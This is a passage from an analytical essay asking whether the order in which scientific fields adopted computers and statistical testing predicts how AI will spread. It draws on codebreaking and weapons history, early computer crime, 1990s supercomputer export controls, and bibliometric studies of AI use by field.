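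NSFNET, a later network, produced a somewhat different pattern. The National Science Foundation set it up in 1985 to link its supercomputers, then extended it to universities. The economist Ezra Goldstein (2024) found in *Communication costs in science* that connection raised citations per paper by more than 10 percent, mostly at middle- and top-tier institutions. Citations between fields fell, so easier communication did not necessarily help methods spread from one science to another.

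All these studies compare people or universities, and none ranks the sciences by how much they gained. The closest to a comparison of fields is a patent study, *ICT, Collaboration, and Science-Based Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2020). It found that inventors with university ties patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, and that the additional patents came from fields where people can easily write their knowledge down. E-mail can carry a formula or a data file, but it conveys tacit knowledge poorly.

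### Statistical testing takes another route

Statistical testing spread through the sciences in a different order, and it had spread widely before computers could help. It began in agriculture. From 1919 to 1933 Ronald Fisher worked at Rothamsted, an English research station with years of data from field experiments. Two plots with the same fertiliser never yield exactly the same crop, so researchers could not easily tell whether a better harvest came from the fertiliser or from the soil.

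Fisher's analysis of variance compares the differences between treatments with the differences among plots that had the same treatment:

F = [Σ nᵢ(x̄ᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1)] / [Σ Σ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ)² / (N − k)]

Here k is the number of treatments, N is the number of plots, nᵢ is the number of plots given treatment i, x̄ᵢ is the average yield of those plots, x̄ is the average yield of all plots, and xᵢⱼ is the yield of a single plot. Suppose three fertilisers are each used on three plots, and the yields are 10, 11 and 12 sacks for the first; 12, 13 and 14 for the second; and 14, 15 and 16 for the third. The top of the fraction is 24/2, or 12, and the bottom is 6/6, or 1, so F is 12. If the fertilisers were equally good and the usual assumptions held, an F of 12 or more would occur about 0.8 percent of the time. That probability is the p-value, and researchers came to call a result "statistically significant"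 when its p-value was below 5 percent.

Anyone can do these sums on paper in a few minutes, but researchers had lacked a rule for drawing conclusions from a few variable plots. Fisher's 1925 handbook supplied the rules with worked examples and printed tables of cut-off values, so users did not have to derive anything. In 1937 George Snedecor, a mathematician at Iowa State College, wrote a simpler version, which was a package in much the same sense as SPSS, but on paper. According to *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (Ting, 2026), Snedecor's book did much to popularise Fisher's methods in the United States, and an obituary called it a "cookbook" that most people working with noisy data loved.

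Psychologists adopted the method next. Hubbard and Ryan (2000) examined articles from 12 American Psychological Association journals, covering most of the twentieth century. *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing as the Gold Standard* (Arshinoff, 2024) reports their finding that before 1940, most articles with numerical data did not test for significance, and those that did used several methods. The share of articles using p-values reached half in the 1950s and more than 90 percent in later decades. Psychologists had a problem much like Fisher's, since people vary at least as much as plots of land. They also wanted their subject to count as a science. James McKeen Cattell, an early American psychologist, had written in 1890 that psychology needed "a foundation of experiment and measurement" to become as exact as physics.

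Ting adds a third explanation, a shortage of experts. Only three American universities had statistics departments before the Second World War. Afterwards, federal money brought more than two million veterans into higher education, and departments had to find people to teach them statistics. In 1959 the American Statistical Association was still holding meetings about the shortage. Teachers with little statistical training could teach a fixed procedure, and editors could check it at a glance.

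Textbooks taught a mixture of two methods that neither Fisher nor Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson would have recommended. Fisher treated a small p-value as evidence against one hypothesis, and later insisted that no fixed threshold could replace judgement. Neyman and Pearson wanted a rule for choosing between two precisely stated hypotheses, with known error rates over many uses. Textbook writers kept the 5 percent threshold and the automatic decision, but dropped Fisher's judgement and the precise second hypothesis. In 1948 the statistician Harold Hotelling complained of students carefully drilled "in methods that ought never to be used". A package can therefore spread a method, and mistakes with it, well beyond the people who understand it.

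Ting's explanation works better for how the procedure became fixed than for why it started. Most articles in the journals Hubbard and Ryan studied already used significance tests by about 1940, four years before Congress passed the law that paid for veterans' education. Some textbooks had also mixed the two theories before the war. Physics and engineering grew rapidly after 1945 too, with the same shortage of statisticians, but the 5 percent test never became their usual standard of proof. The shortage seems to have mattered most in fields where the data also varied widely and little theory was precise enough to test in other ways.

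Medicine followed later, at least in its leading journals. Emerson and Colditz (1983), in *Use of Statistical Analysis in the New England Journal of Medicine*, sorted 760 articles from 1978 and 1979. A reader who understood only percentages, averages and standard deviations could follow the statistics in 58 percent of them. By 2004 the figure had fallen to about 12 percent, according to a survey that Arnold and colleagues cite. The two surveys may have covered different kinds of article, but the drop is too large for that to explain much of it.

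The type of statistics changed too. Horton and Switzer found more sophisticated methods in the same journal in 2004 and 2005 than in the 1970s, and *Statistical Methods in the Journal* (Sato, Gosho and colleagues, 2017) found that the trend had continued in 2015. By then, according to a summary from the University of Tsukuba (2017), 57 percent of articles used survival analysis and 62 percent reported how the researchers had chosen their sample size, while simple methods such as the t-test were in decline. The use of statistics also varied within medicine. Strasak, Zaman and colleagues (2007) found methods for drawing conclusions beyond the sample in 94.5 percent of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes mostly clinical research, and 82.4 percent of those in *Nature Medicine*, which publishes more laboratory science.

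### A trait of the field or a shortage

No survey counts significance tests across all 26 of the fields that Aldighieri and Malpassi ranked, so nobody can calculate a correlation between the two orders, but a rough comparison is still useful. Physics and engineering were among the early adopters of computers, but significance testing never became as central to them as it did to psychology. Psychology was among the first fields to make significance testing routine, even though the social sciences as a group trailed the physical sciences in computer use. Most of biology adopted computers late, then came to depend on them within about fifteen years of the new sequencing methods.

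The same fields did not lead each time, so a field's place in the order is better explained by which of its bottlenecks the new method relieves than by a general quickness to adopt new things. Digital computers helped people who had too much arithmetic, significance tests helped people who had variable data and no agreed way to judge them, and software packages helped people who could not program.

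The two orders are partly connected, however. Aldighieri and Malpassi's measure of calculation includes statistical techniques, and Fisher's methods gave agricultural researchers a lot of arithmetic to do. Researchers in fields that adopted statistics therefore had a reason to want computers later. This probably helps explain why SAS came from agriculture and SPSS from the social sciences.

Some advantages also carry over from one technology to the next. Rich universities got BITNET early, and Aldighieri and Malpassi found that scientists who were already productive were more likely to use a new computer. Wealth and talent help people get a technology, but the network studies suggest they are poor predictors of who will gain most from it.

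The bottleneck explanation also has a weakness, which is that after a technology has spread, it is easy to find something each early adopter lacked and call it the bottleneck. To be useful for forecasting, the explanation needs a measure of the shortage that someone could have taken beforehand. Aldighieri and Malpassi have one for arithmetic. For statistics, someone in 1920 might have measured how much results varied when researchers repeated an experiment, and guessed that agricultural researchers would want Fisher's methods more than physicists would. Nobody seems to have tested that guess across many fields.

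Different forms of AI may relieve different bottlenecks. An AI assistant takes packaging a step further because it can write the program as well as run it. *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2023) covers research up to 2020, before such assistants were common. It found that scientists who had worked with computer scientists were more likely to adopt AI, while access to powerful computers mattered in only a few fields, such as chemistry and medicine. This suggests that most fields were short of know-how, and an order based on who once lacked calculating power is a poor guide to who lacks know-how.

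Bottlenecks can also appear after a forecast is made. In 1960 nobody could have measured biologists' need to search sequence databases, because hardly any sequences existed. A forecaster who asked biologists then what they lacked might have ranked biology near the bottom, and that ranking would have been accurate until about 1980.

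## What computers did for weapons, codebreaking and crime

Codebreakers and weapons designers had electronic computers before almost all university scientists did, and criminals came later. Their record is the closest historical test of whether the order in which the sciences adopted computers could have predicted harmful uses. Military work shows how soon people with money and a strong reason could turn computers against an enemy, but it is not the same as wrongdoing. Wartime codebreaking, for example, helped defeat Nazi Germany.

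### Codebreaking and gunnery

According to the National Academies' *Brief History of Supercomputing*, Colossus, a British codebreaking machine, was arguably the first working electronic digital computer. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park first used it on a real job in February 1944, and had ten by the end of the war in Europe. They used it against the German army's Lorenz machine, which disguised each letter of a message by combining it with letters generated by a set of rotating wheels. To read a message, the codebreakers had to work out where the wheels had started.

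Colossus read the intercepted message from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 characters a second. On each pass it tried one pair of starting positions for two of the wheels and counted how often a certain pattern appeared. A wrong pair gave the pattern about half the time, and the right pair gave it slightly more often. In a message of 5,000 characters, a right pair that gave the pattern 54 percent of the time would produce a count of 2,700, which would stand out because wrong pairs would usually produce counts between 2,430 and 2,570. The two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so there were 1,271 pairs to try. At one second each, Colossus could try them all in 21 minutes. A clerk checking two characters a second would need about 22 forty-hour weeks.

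Codebreaking with Colossus was more like the sequence searches that biologists took up decades later than like solving a physicist's equations. The British government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so anyone who ranked the early uses of computers from public records in 1960 would have missed what may have been the first.

The US Army wanted a computer to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out the path of one shell, and a table required thousands of paths. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory first paid the National Cash Register company to build a machine and turned down a proposal from J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly at the University of Pennsylvania. Then the Navy took over the company's engineers for codebreaking, and the laboratory paid for Eckert and Mauchly's ENIAC instead. The war ended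 before ENIAC was ready, and scientists reportedly used it for nuclear weapons calculations before the Army formally took delivery.

Defence kept its lead in computing after the war. Manufacturers began producing computers in quantity in 1953, with 20 of one model and 19 of another, and according to the National Academies all of them went to defence customers. Aldighieri and Malpassi count only 16 American universities that had a computer before 1955. The National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, was the main sponsor of the fastest machines for most of the 1950s. Codebreakers also helped found the computer industry. The firm that built one of the two 1953 models had started with 55 technical staff, 40 of them from the Navy's communications intelligence office in Washington.

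Ballistics and nuclear physics required a lot of calculation, so their early use of computers fits the rule that Aldighieri and Malpassi found in the sciences. But a forecaster who looked for military uses only in fields whose university departments had already adopted computers would have been years too late.

### The bomb came before the computer

Nuclear weapons designers wanted computers as much as anyone, but they built the first bombs without them. At Los Alamos, one group worked desk calculators by hand and another ran punched cards through IBM accounting machines (*The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, 2021). Hand calculation alone was impractical for one of the two bomb designs, according to *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), so later accounts that mention only slide rules or mechanical calculators understate the effort.

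Using the punched-card machines took unusual people. The project was too secret for IBM to send a crew to install them, and the machines arrived before the IBM technician the laboratory had requested through the Army, so Richard Feynman and two colleagues assembled them. The physicist Hans Bethe believed nobody outside IBM had done so before.

Computers helped scientists design later nuclear weapons, but the first atomic bombs were built without an electronic computer. Los Alamos did not have one of its own until 1952, seven years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the meantime, scientists from the weapons laboratories borrowed a computer at the National Bureau of Standards and ran calculations on the floor of the UNIVAC factory in Philadelphia.

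Chemical and biological weapons depended on computing even less. Armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, and the United States ran a biological weapons programme from 1943 to 1969, when most biologists still had little use for computers. Biology's late adoption of computing therefore did not predict when governments could turn it into a weapon.

### Computer crime from the inside

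Thieves could steal by computer only once businesses kept something valuable on computers. Large American companies began using computers for payrolls and accounts in the mid-1950s. The first federal prosecution for a computer crime followed a 1966 case in Minneapolis, in which a programmer had altered a bank's program to ignore overdrafts on the programmer's own account.

Donn Parker, a researcher at the Stanford Research Institute, made the best-known early collection of computer crime cases. He and two colleagues published an analysis of about 150 of them in 1973, and his book *Crime by Computer* followed in 1976. Many of the culprits were employees who abused the access their jobs gave them, and they often needed little technical skill. In the early 1970s, the chief teller of a New York savings bank took about $1.5 million from customers' accounts, using an ordinary terminal to move money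 between records and hide the gaps. The theft came to light after police raided a bookmaker and wondered how a teller could afford such large bets. At the Equity Funding insurance company, managers and staff used computers to help invent about 64,000 policies, which they sold to other insurers.

Parker's collection is a biased sample. Banks had good reason to keep quiet about thefts, and the cases that reached the newspapers were probably the largest or strangest. John Taber, a critic of this research, complained in 1980 that many of the cases rested on press reports that nobody had properly checked. The collection is good evidence that insiders committed computer crimes in the 1960s and 1970s, but we can't use it to estimate reliably how many did so or how much they took.

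### Outsiders and viruses

Outsiders became a serious problem once people could reach other organisations' computers by telephone from home. In 1983 the FBI identified a group of young people in Milwaukee, known as the 414s after their area code, who had got into dozens of computers, including one at Los Alamos. They often got in by trying standard passwords that the owners had never changed. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, looked into a 75-cent error in the accounts and eventually traced it to an intruder in West Germany. The intruder belonged to a group selling American material to Soviet intelligence.

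Viruses, programs that copy themselves from one computer or disk to another, spread along with personal computers. Apple introduced its first commercially successful machine in 1977, and a high-school student wrote a virus for it in 1982. IBM's personal computer went on sale in 1981, and two brothers in Pakistan released a virus for it in 1986. Each virus appeared about five years after the machine it ran on. Neither was meant to do much damage, but both spread to strangers' computers.

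In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread by itself through the Internet. A design mistake made it copy itself far too often, and it overwhelmed many of the computers it reached. The usual estimate is 6,000 machines, or about a tenth of those connected, although this was little more than a guess. One student could do this much harm because so many organisations had connected similar computers with the same weaknesses. The number of connected targets explains the timing of the attack better than the date when any science adopted computing.

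### Export controls as a forecast

The American government made its own forecast of where computers would help an enemy, and used it to decide which ones companies could sell abroad. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed permission to sell nearly any computer to a communist country. This rule became impossible to enforce once there were millions of small, cheap machines, so in January 1985 the Commerce Department began lifting controls on personal computers.

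Officials then had to decide how fast a computer could be before its sale needed special approval. From 1984 the United States and Japan, the main producers, kept an unpublished list of about ten of the fastest models. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public threshold based on the peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer that Los Alamos had received in 1976. From 1991 the two governments measured speed in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which depends only on the hardware, not on how well it runs a particular program. They set the threshold at 195 Mtops and raised it to 1,500 in early 1994.

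The Commerce and Defense departments then paid for a study of whether the controls still made sense. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) identified three assumptions behind them. Some important military problems had to be impossible to solve, or to solve well, without a fast computer. Hostile countries had to have the scientists and military means to use the results. Governments had to be able to keep the computers away from those countries. In terms of uplift, a fast computer had to add a lot over a slower one, its user had to have the complementary assets, and no equivalent could be on sale elsewhere.

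Goodman and colleagues based the lowest sensible threshold on which computers governments could no longer keep track of. Small machines are hard to track when dealers sell them by the thousand and owners can upgrade them without help. In mid-1995 they put the limit of control at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. They based the highest sensible threshold on the least demanding military work that required a machine faster than that limit. One group of research and design projects needed at least about 7,000 Mtops, and a group of battlefield uses needed at least about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 Mtops would therefore have worked in 1995, but probably for less than two years.

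### How much computing weapons needed

Engineers generally use the best computer they can afford, which may be much faster than the one they need. Goodman and colleagues therefore asked them to name the slowest computer that would have done the job. The study reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications, but it lasted only three months and the researchers could interview only a small fraction of the teams. They warned that some answers were rather subjective. The table gives some of the results in Mtops.

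| Military application | Computer used | Slowest that would have served |
|---|---:|---:|
| F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| A competing design for a stealth bomber | 189 | 189 |
| F-22 fighter | 958 | probably 189 |
| A candidate design for a later strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Reducing submarine noise in shallow water | 21,125 | 21,125 |

In the first row, the figure of 189 is probably wrong, because Goodman and colleagues date the F-117A's design to 1978–1980 but name an IBM computer that went on sale only in 1985. The estimate of 0.8 came from senior computing staff at Lockheed, the manufacturer, and refers to a machine that existed at the time.

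Accounts also differ on why the aircraft has flat panels. Goodman and colleagues call it a myth that the designers lacked the computing power for curves, and attribute the shape to the radar frequencies that the aircraft had to avoid. Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that built it, wrote in a 1994 memoir that the designers did lack the computing power. If Rich was right, they worked around slow computers by simplifying the shape, much as meteorologists had simplified their equations to suit ENIAC. Either way, computing was not the main obstacle for a country that wanted a stealth aircraft. Goodman and colleagues thought advanced materials would be harder to master.

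One of the main justifications for the controls had long been that designing nuclear weapons took enormous computing power. Goodman and colleagues wrote, "This is not and never was true." An ordinary personal computer of 1995 was far more powerful than anything at wartime Los Alamos. For advanced weapons, Goodman and colleagues considered data from nuclear tests more important than fast computers, because the design programs depended on those data.

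A 1998 Department of Energy study reached a similar conclusion, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Fast computers would most help China, which already had nuclear weapons, particularly if a treaty banned further testing. They would help Russia less, because it had tested so many weapons that it had less to learn from simulation. A country just starting out could probably build only rudimentary weapons, for which personal computers were adequate. The department also judged that India and Pakistan might make better use of fast computers after their May 1998 tests, because they now had test data to use. Fast computers therefore helped countries that already had expertise, and could help them more once they gained something else, such as test data.

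The amount of calculation a project needed was a poor guide to how much harm it could do. The greatest demand for speed came from less notorious work. One submarine project ran a program for 10 to 20 hours at a time on one of the fastest Cray computers and had to repeat it at least 2,000 times, or between two and five years of continuous running. A global weather forecast with a resolution of 120 kilometres needed only a 200-Mtops workstation, but a military forecast at 45 kilometres needed more than 10,000 Mtops. Over two thirds of the weapons development work for which Goodman and colleagues had data could run on computers that governments could no longer control.

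The Soviet Union's experience suggests that a capable country could also get by with slower machines. Soviet scientists could not rely on Western computers, and their own industry could not make a single-chip processor to match the one in an ordinary American personal computer of the late 1980s. They responded by improving their mathematical models and methods of calculation. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) reports that its Russian co-authors considered this approach very successful for high-priority work. One of them headed computational mathematics at a nuclear weapons laboratory, and so knew the subject directly but also had some reason to praise the results.

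### How the official forecast fared

In January 1996 the government raised the thresholds again. For Russia, China and similar countries, companies now needed a licence above 2,000 Mtops for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian ones. GAO criticised the 1995 study that officials had relied on, finding no solid evidence for the claim that computers below the new limits were impossible to control. GAO also objected that the study examined only American military uses, although its sponsors had asked what countries of concern could do with the machines. The second criticism matters more for forecasting misuse, because what well-equipped American engineers did with fast computers is weak evidence of what anyone else could do.

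The dispute about control continued in 1998, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration declared that the study's predictions of wide availability had proved correct. But GAO found that year that countries such as Russia and China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign manufacturers without restrictions. Some American machines had got past the controls, including 17 that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained illegally. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in that case and was fined $8.5 million. The dispute persisted partly because neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", as a later GAO report, also called *Export Controls* (2000), pointed out.

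Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, published in 1998 by CISAC, the Stanford centre that had produced the first study. They found many military uses for fast computers, but had increasing difficulty finding any that strongly met all three assumptions. By 2002 the threshold for countries such as Russia and China was 190,000 Mtops. Two years later most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). Even the slowest of these was about six times as fast as the Cray on which engineers had designed the F-22.

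### Access and delay

Governments were using computers for codebreaking and weapons by the mid-1940s, about ten years before American universities had many of them. Private wrongdoers started using them later, roughly a decade after businesses began keeping accounts on computers and five years after each of the two personal computers went on sale. These estimates are at best a rough guide, because they are based on a handful of famous cases and earlier crimes may have gone unnoticed.

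Governments could move first because they paid for the machines and already employed the mathematicians, engineers and physicists who could use them. The bank teller lacked these resources but had a terminal, a position of trust and knowledge of the bank's routines. The 414s had home computers and telephone lines, and relied on other people being careless with passwords.

Codebreaking took much longer to pass from governments to private groups. One way to break a cipher is to try every possible key. Many computers can split the keys between them, so ten times as many machines take about a tenth of the time. By 1995 Goodman and colleagues no longer considered codebreaking a good reason to restrict exports, since networks of ordinary computers could do a good deal of the work. In 1998, 54 years after Colossus began operating, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent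 less than $250,000 on a machine that broke a message in the government's standard civilian cipher in 56 hours.

A forecaster in 1950 who ranked harmful uses of computers by how much calculation they involved would have put ballistics and nuclear design near the top, and would have correctly predicted how governments would use them. But the ranking would have done little to help a bank anticipate computer theft, which its own employees were likely to be the first to commit.

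## Whether AI is spreading through the sciences in the same order

The forecast depends first on whether the fields that took up computers early are also taking up AI early. Checking this requires comparing counts of AI papers by field with Aldighieri and Malpassi's counts of computer papers. Several groups have counted AI papers by field, but they disagree about the order in which fields are taking up AI, mostly because they define the fields and the use of AI differently.

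### Using AI and writing about it

Keyword searches worked well for tracking early computer use because most papers that mentioned a computer also used one. AI use is harder to count this way because so many people now write about AI without using it. A law professor's article on who should pay when a self-driving car crashes counts as AI engagement, which means mentioning AI terms in a paper, but a radiologist who trains a model to find tumours in scans has adopted AI as a research method.

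Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, measured adoption of AI separately from engagement with it in about 227 million works published from 1960 to 2024. They took the works from OpenAlex, the catalogue that Aldighieri and Malpassi used, which makes a comparison with computing easier. They measured adoption with a language model, which first copied out the sentences about the study's methods from each abstract, then listed those methods and labelled each one as AI or not. An abstract that mentions AI only as background should therefore not count as adoption. The researchers measured engagement by searching for 60 AI terms.

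Five people then coded 911 abstracts by hand, with three of them reading each one. Judged against the final agreed answers, 85.8 percent of the works the model labelled as using AI did so (its precision), and it found 97.9 percent of the works that used AI (its recall). These figures imply that for every 100 AI works it correctly identified, the model missed about two and wrongly included about 17, although Castro-Torres and colleagues write that it missed more works than it wrongly included. Some of the mistakes were reviews that discussed AI without using it. Others involved unrelated terms such as "autoinducer", a signalling molecule in bacteria that biologists also abbreviate to AI. The mistakes would not change the order of the fields if the error rate were the same in each, but the rate probably varies.

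The table gives the results for 2024, as a share of the works that reported any research method.

| Domain | Works using AI | Leading field |
|---|---:|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | Computer science, 23.5% |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | Neuroscience, about 10% |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | Cardiology, 5.4% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | Business, management and accounting, 5.7% |

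The differences within a domain can be as large as those between domains. Molecular biology and plant science were above 5 percent, while ecology and the agricultural sciences were below 1 percent. Education and the arts and humanities were also below 1 percent. Chemistry and materials science had the lowest shares in the physical sciences but were still ahead of most fields in the other three domains. The health sciences varied the least, with most fields between 3 and 4 percent.

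The physical sciences also started first. Their use of AI began to grow steadily in the late 1980s and reached about 1 percent in the 1990s. In the other domains, it grew slowly from the 1990s and began growing rapidly only around 2016. The late starters have since grown fastest. Between 2005 and 2024, the AI share rose 20-fold in medicine but only 2.9-fold in control and systems engineering, an early adopter that still ranks second only to computer science. The share grew more than tenfold in seventeen fields, only one of them in the physical sciences. Fast growth from a very small base is typical of the early part of an S-curve, so we can't tell from these rates whether medicine will eventually catch up with engineering.

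### Why another count gives another order

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI ranks the fields differently in its annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. In 2025, AI papers made up 8.8 percent of output in Earth science, 6.5 percent in the life sciences and 5.8 percent in the physical sciences, which rank first in the other count.

Most of the contradiction probably comes from different definitions of "physical sciences". Castro-Torres and colleagues include engineering and computer science, and Stanford HAI leaves both out. For example, if computer science made up a fifth of the works in the larger group, an AI share of only 7.5 percent in the rest would bring the total to 10.7 percent. Excluding control and systems engineering as well would lower that 7.5 percent further. Stanford HAI's own categories are also hard to separate, because it counts meteorology and oceanography as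 physical sciences but reports Earth science separately.

The two sources also calculate AI's share of research differently. Stanford HAI divides the papers that mention AI by all papers, while Castro-Torres and colleagues divide the works that use AI by those that report a method. A field with many purely theoretical papers, such as mathematics, may look further behind by Stanford HAI's measure, because the total includes papers that nobody would expect to use AI on data.

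Castro-Torres and colleagues found a third order when they checked about 348,000 full articles from *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that covers every science. Using the whole text instead of the abstract raised the share of articles found to use AI from 2.1 to 7.6 percent. The physical sciences still led at 17.0 percent, but the social sciences came second at 11.2 percent, ahead of the life sciences (7.1 percent) and medicine (4.5 percent).

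The choice of journal explains the change in order better than omissions from abstracts do. Some social scientists use AI without mentioning it in their abstracts, but the social sciences also came second in *PLOS ONE* when the model had only the abstracts. *PLOS ONE* publishes mostly quantitative research, so its social science articles include few by historians or literary scholars. Social scientists who already work with numbers seem to be taking up AI much faster than their domain as a whole.

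### How well the two orders match

Aldighieri and Malpassi found that the physical sciences used early computers most, followed by the social sciences, with the life and health sciences well behind. If we treat the last two as tied, the rank correlation between the computing order and the AI order is 0.32 with the OpenAlex figures and 0.95 with the *PLOS ONE* figures. With only four domains, neither number is strong evidence. Shuffling the domains at random would give a correlation of at least 0.32 a third of the time, and at least 0.95 about one time in twelve.

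Individual fields are more informative, although only a few have comparable evidence for both technologies.

| Field | Computers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Among the first users | Control and systems engineering is second only to computer science |
| Mathematics | Among the first users, but with a fairly low share by 1980 | Growing since 2005, without the steep recent rise seen elsewhere |
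| Earth science | First successful computer weather forecast in 1950 | Highest share in Stanford HAI's count |
| Chemistry | Quantum chemists used computers from 1950 | Near the bottom of the physical sciences, but above most fields in other domains |
| Neuroscience | Nerve physiologists used small computers before most biologists did | Highest share in the life sciences |

The table omits computer science because it would lead both lists almost by definition. Engineering, Earth science and neuroscience fit the forecast well. Neuroscience belongs to a domain that was late to computing, so a forecast based only on the order of the domains would have ranked it too low.

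Mathematics fits less well, perhaps because older kinds of AI learn patterns from data, which most mathematicians don't have. Newer systems can write proofs, and by September 2026 they had solved some open problems (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Like Griliches's Southern farmers, mathematicians may have been waiting for a version that suited them, and a forecaster who looked at their use of AI in 2024 could easily have mistaken the lack of a suitable product for a lack of interest.

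The agricultural sciences also suggest that early adoption isn't a permanent trait. Agricultural researchers were early users of statistical tests and statistical software, but their AI share is among the lowest. The category also includes a good deal of general biology, so crop scientists alone might rank higher.

The papers give some idea of why fields keep their places in the order. Between a third and a half of the works that use AI also report linear models (statistical methods such as regression), compared with about a quarter of the works that use other methods. Almost 75 percent of the AI works cite at least one work from computer science, compared with less than 30 percent of the others. The people who have taken up AI are therefore mainly those who already used statistics and followed computer science, and such people are more common in fields that took up computers early. This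 supports the first link, but the reason seems to be know-how more than a shortage of calculation.

Use of AI is also concentrated within fields. In most fields, the five most common topics account for a share of AI works that is about 20 percentage points higher than for other works. As with computers, a field's average may be a poor guide to use in any one specialty.

### Whether the fields with the most data lead

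Calculation intensity was the best predictor of how early a field used computers, but for AI, the amount of usable data a field has may predict early use as well. Stanford HAI observes that the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology, physics, chemistry and materials science, more than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models. Hao and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) that scientists who use AI crowd into topics that already have plenty of data.

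One reason to expect this of specialised AI models is that they need existing data to learn from. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists had previously relied on slow experimental methods such as X-ray crystallography (Jedlička, 2026, *Quo Vadis?*). AlphaFold could learn to predict shapes only because crystallographers and others had spent decades determining them and storing the results in a public database. A field with the same need but no such database would have had nothing to train a model on.

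Much of this data exists because of computers, so the two predictors overlap. Crystallographers used computers to work out the protein structures that became AlphaFold's training data. Weather services have kept detailed digital records for decades, and AI models now learn from them. One of these models, FourCastNet 3, produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes. Chemists can also use computers to make the data. *Open Molecules 2025*, a public dataset, contains the results of more than 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations, the kind of work Boys began on EDSAC. Early computing therefore helps explain why AI is strong in these fields today.

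The predictors give different forecasts for biology. A forecaster in 2010 would have expected AI to do well in molecular biology if they looked at biologists' huge shared databases of DNA and protein sequences, but not if they looked at how little biologists calculated in the 1940s. Computing power also matters less than one might think. Stanford HAI reports that a genomics model with 200 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, outperformed one with 40 billion.

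Good data in a field doesn't reliably predict how widely the field uses AI. Chemistry and materials science are on Stanford HAI's list of areas with good data and clear breakthroughs, but they have the lowest AI shares in their domain in the count by Castro-Torres and colleagues. Both findings can be true, because a few well-equipped groups can build an important model while most chemists work without AI. For misuse, a breakthrough may matter more than the number of users if outsiders can download the model, and less if they need an expert's help to run it.

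The data explanation, like the bottleneck explanation for computers, is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because nearly every field has large amounts of some kind of data. A fair test would score fields by the size and quality of their public data in, say, 2010, then compare the scores with how AI later spread through those fields.

### Ready-made tools

AI assistants require less data and skill than specialised models, so they might spread in a different order, or in hardly any order. *This Time Is Different* tests this by comparing 84,367 papers that name generative AI algorithms, such as the "transformer" design behind most language models, with 16,674 papers that name ready-made tools, such as ChatGPT.

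The comparison uses the Gini index, which economists usually apply to incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of papers in field i, n is the number of fields, and x̄ is the average number of papers per field. The numerator adds up the differences in paper count between all pairs of fields, counting each pair twice. G is 0 if every field has the same number of papers and close to 1 if one field out of many has them all. For example, G is 0.65 for four fields with 88, 6, 4 and 2 papers, and 0.45 for four fields with 60, 25, 10 and 5.

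These examples are close to the real results. Across 22 fields, the index was 0.656 for algorithms and 0.451 for tools. An index based on paper counts would be above zero even if every field used AI at the same rate, because some fields publish far more than others, so the difference between the two results is more informative than either alone.

Papers on algorithms also had larger teams, with 4.32 authors on average compared with 3.05 for papers on tools. At least one author belonged to a computer science department in 37.6 percent of the algorithm papers and 19.8 percent of the tool papers. In the humanities, where few scholars had used earlier kinds of AI, papers naming generative AI in 2024 outnumbered those on deep learning and older language-processing methods combined. *This Time Is Different* concludes that assistants have removed much of the need for complementary assets.

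If that is right, the first link is weak for assistants. But the evidence is indirect, because the study selects papers with AI terms in their titles or abstracts. This measures engagement with AI rather than use, since a paper that names ChatGPT may study it without using it.

Such papers are probably common. Jedlička cites work by Ding, Lawson and Shapira, who found that generative AI papers grew especially fast in the social sciences, psychology, education and the arts, where scholars study how AI affects society. An education researcher, for example, might study whether students cheat with ChatGPT. Castro-Torres and colleagues, who tried to count only actual use, put both education and the arts and humanities below 1 percent in 2024.

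Papers about ChatGPT could produce all three differences. They would add to the totals in fields that otherwise use little AI, which would lower the Gini index. In the example with 60, 25, 10 and 5 papers, if half of the papers outside the leading field only study the tool, removing them raises the index from 0.45 to 0.56, more than halfway to the figure for algorithms. An essay on chatbots and exams also needs few authors and no computer scientist. Tool papers had teams of the same size or smaller in every field, so the smaller teams do not come only from the humanities. But a field can publish both essays and experiments, and comparing team sizes within a field does not separate the two.

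Counting papers also misses use that nobody reports. A biologist who asks an AI assistant to fix a program or edit a paragraph will rarely mention it in the abstract. The count of tool papers is therefore too high for some fields and too low for others. We need evidence from outside the papers to tell how evenly assistants have spread.

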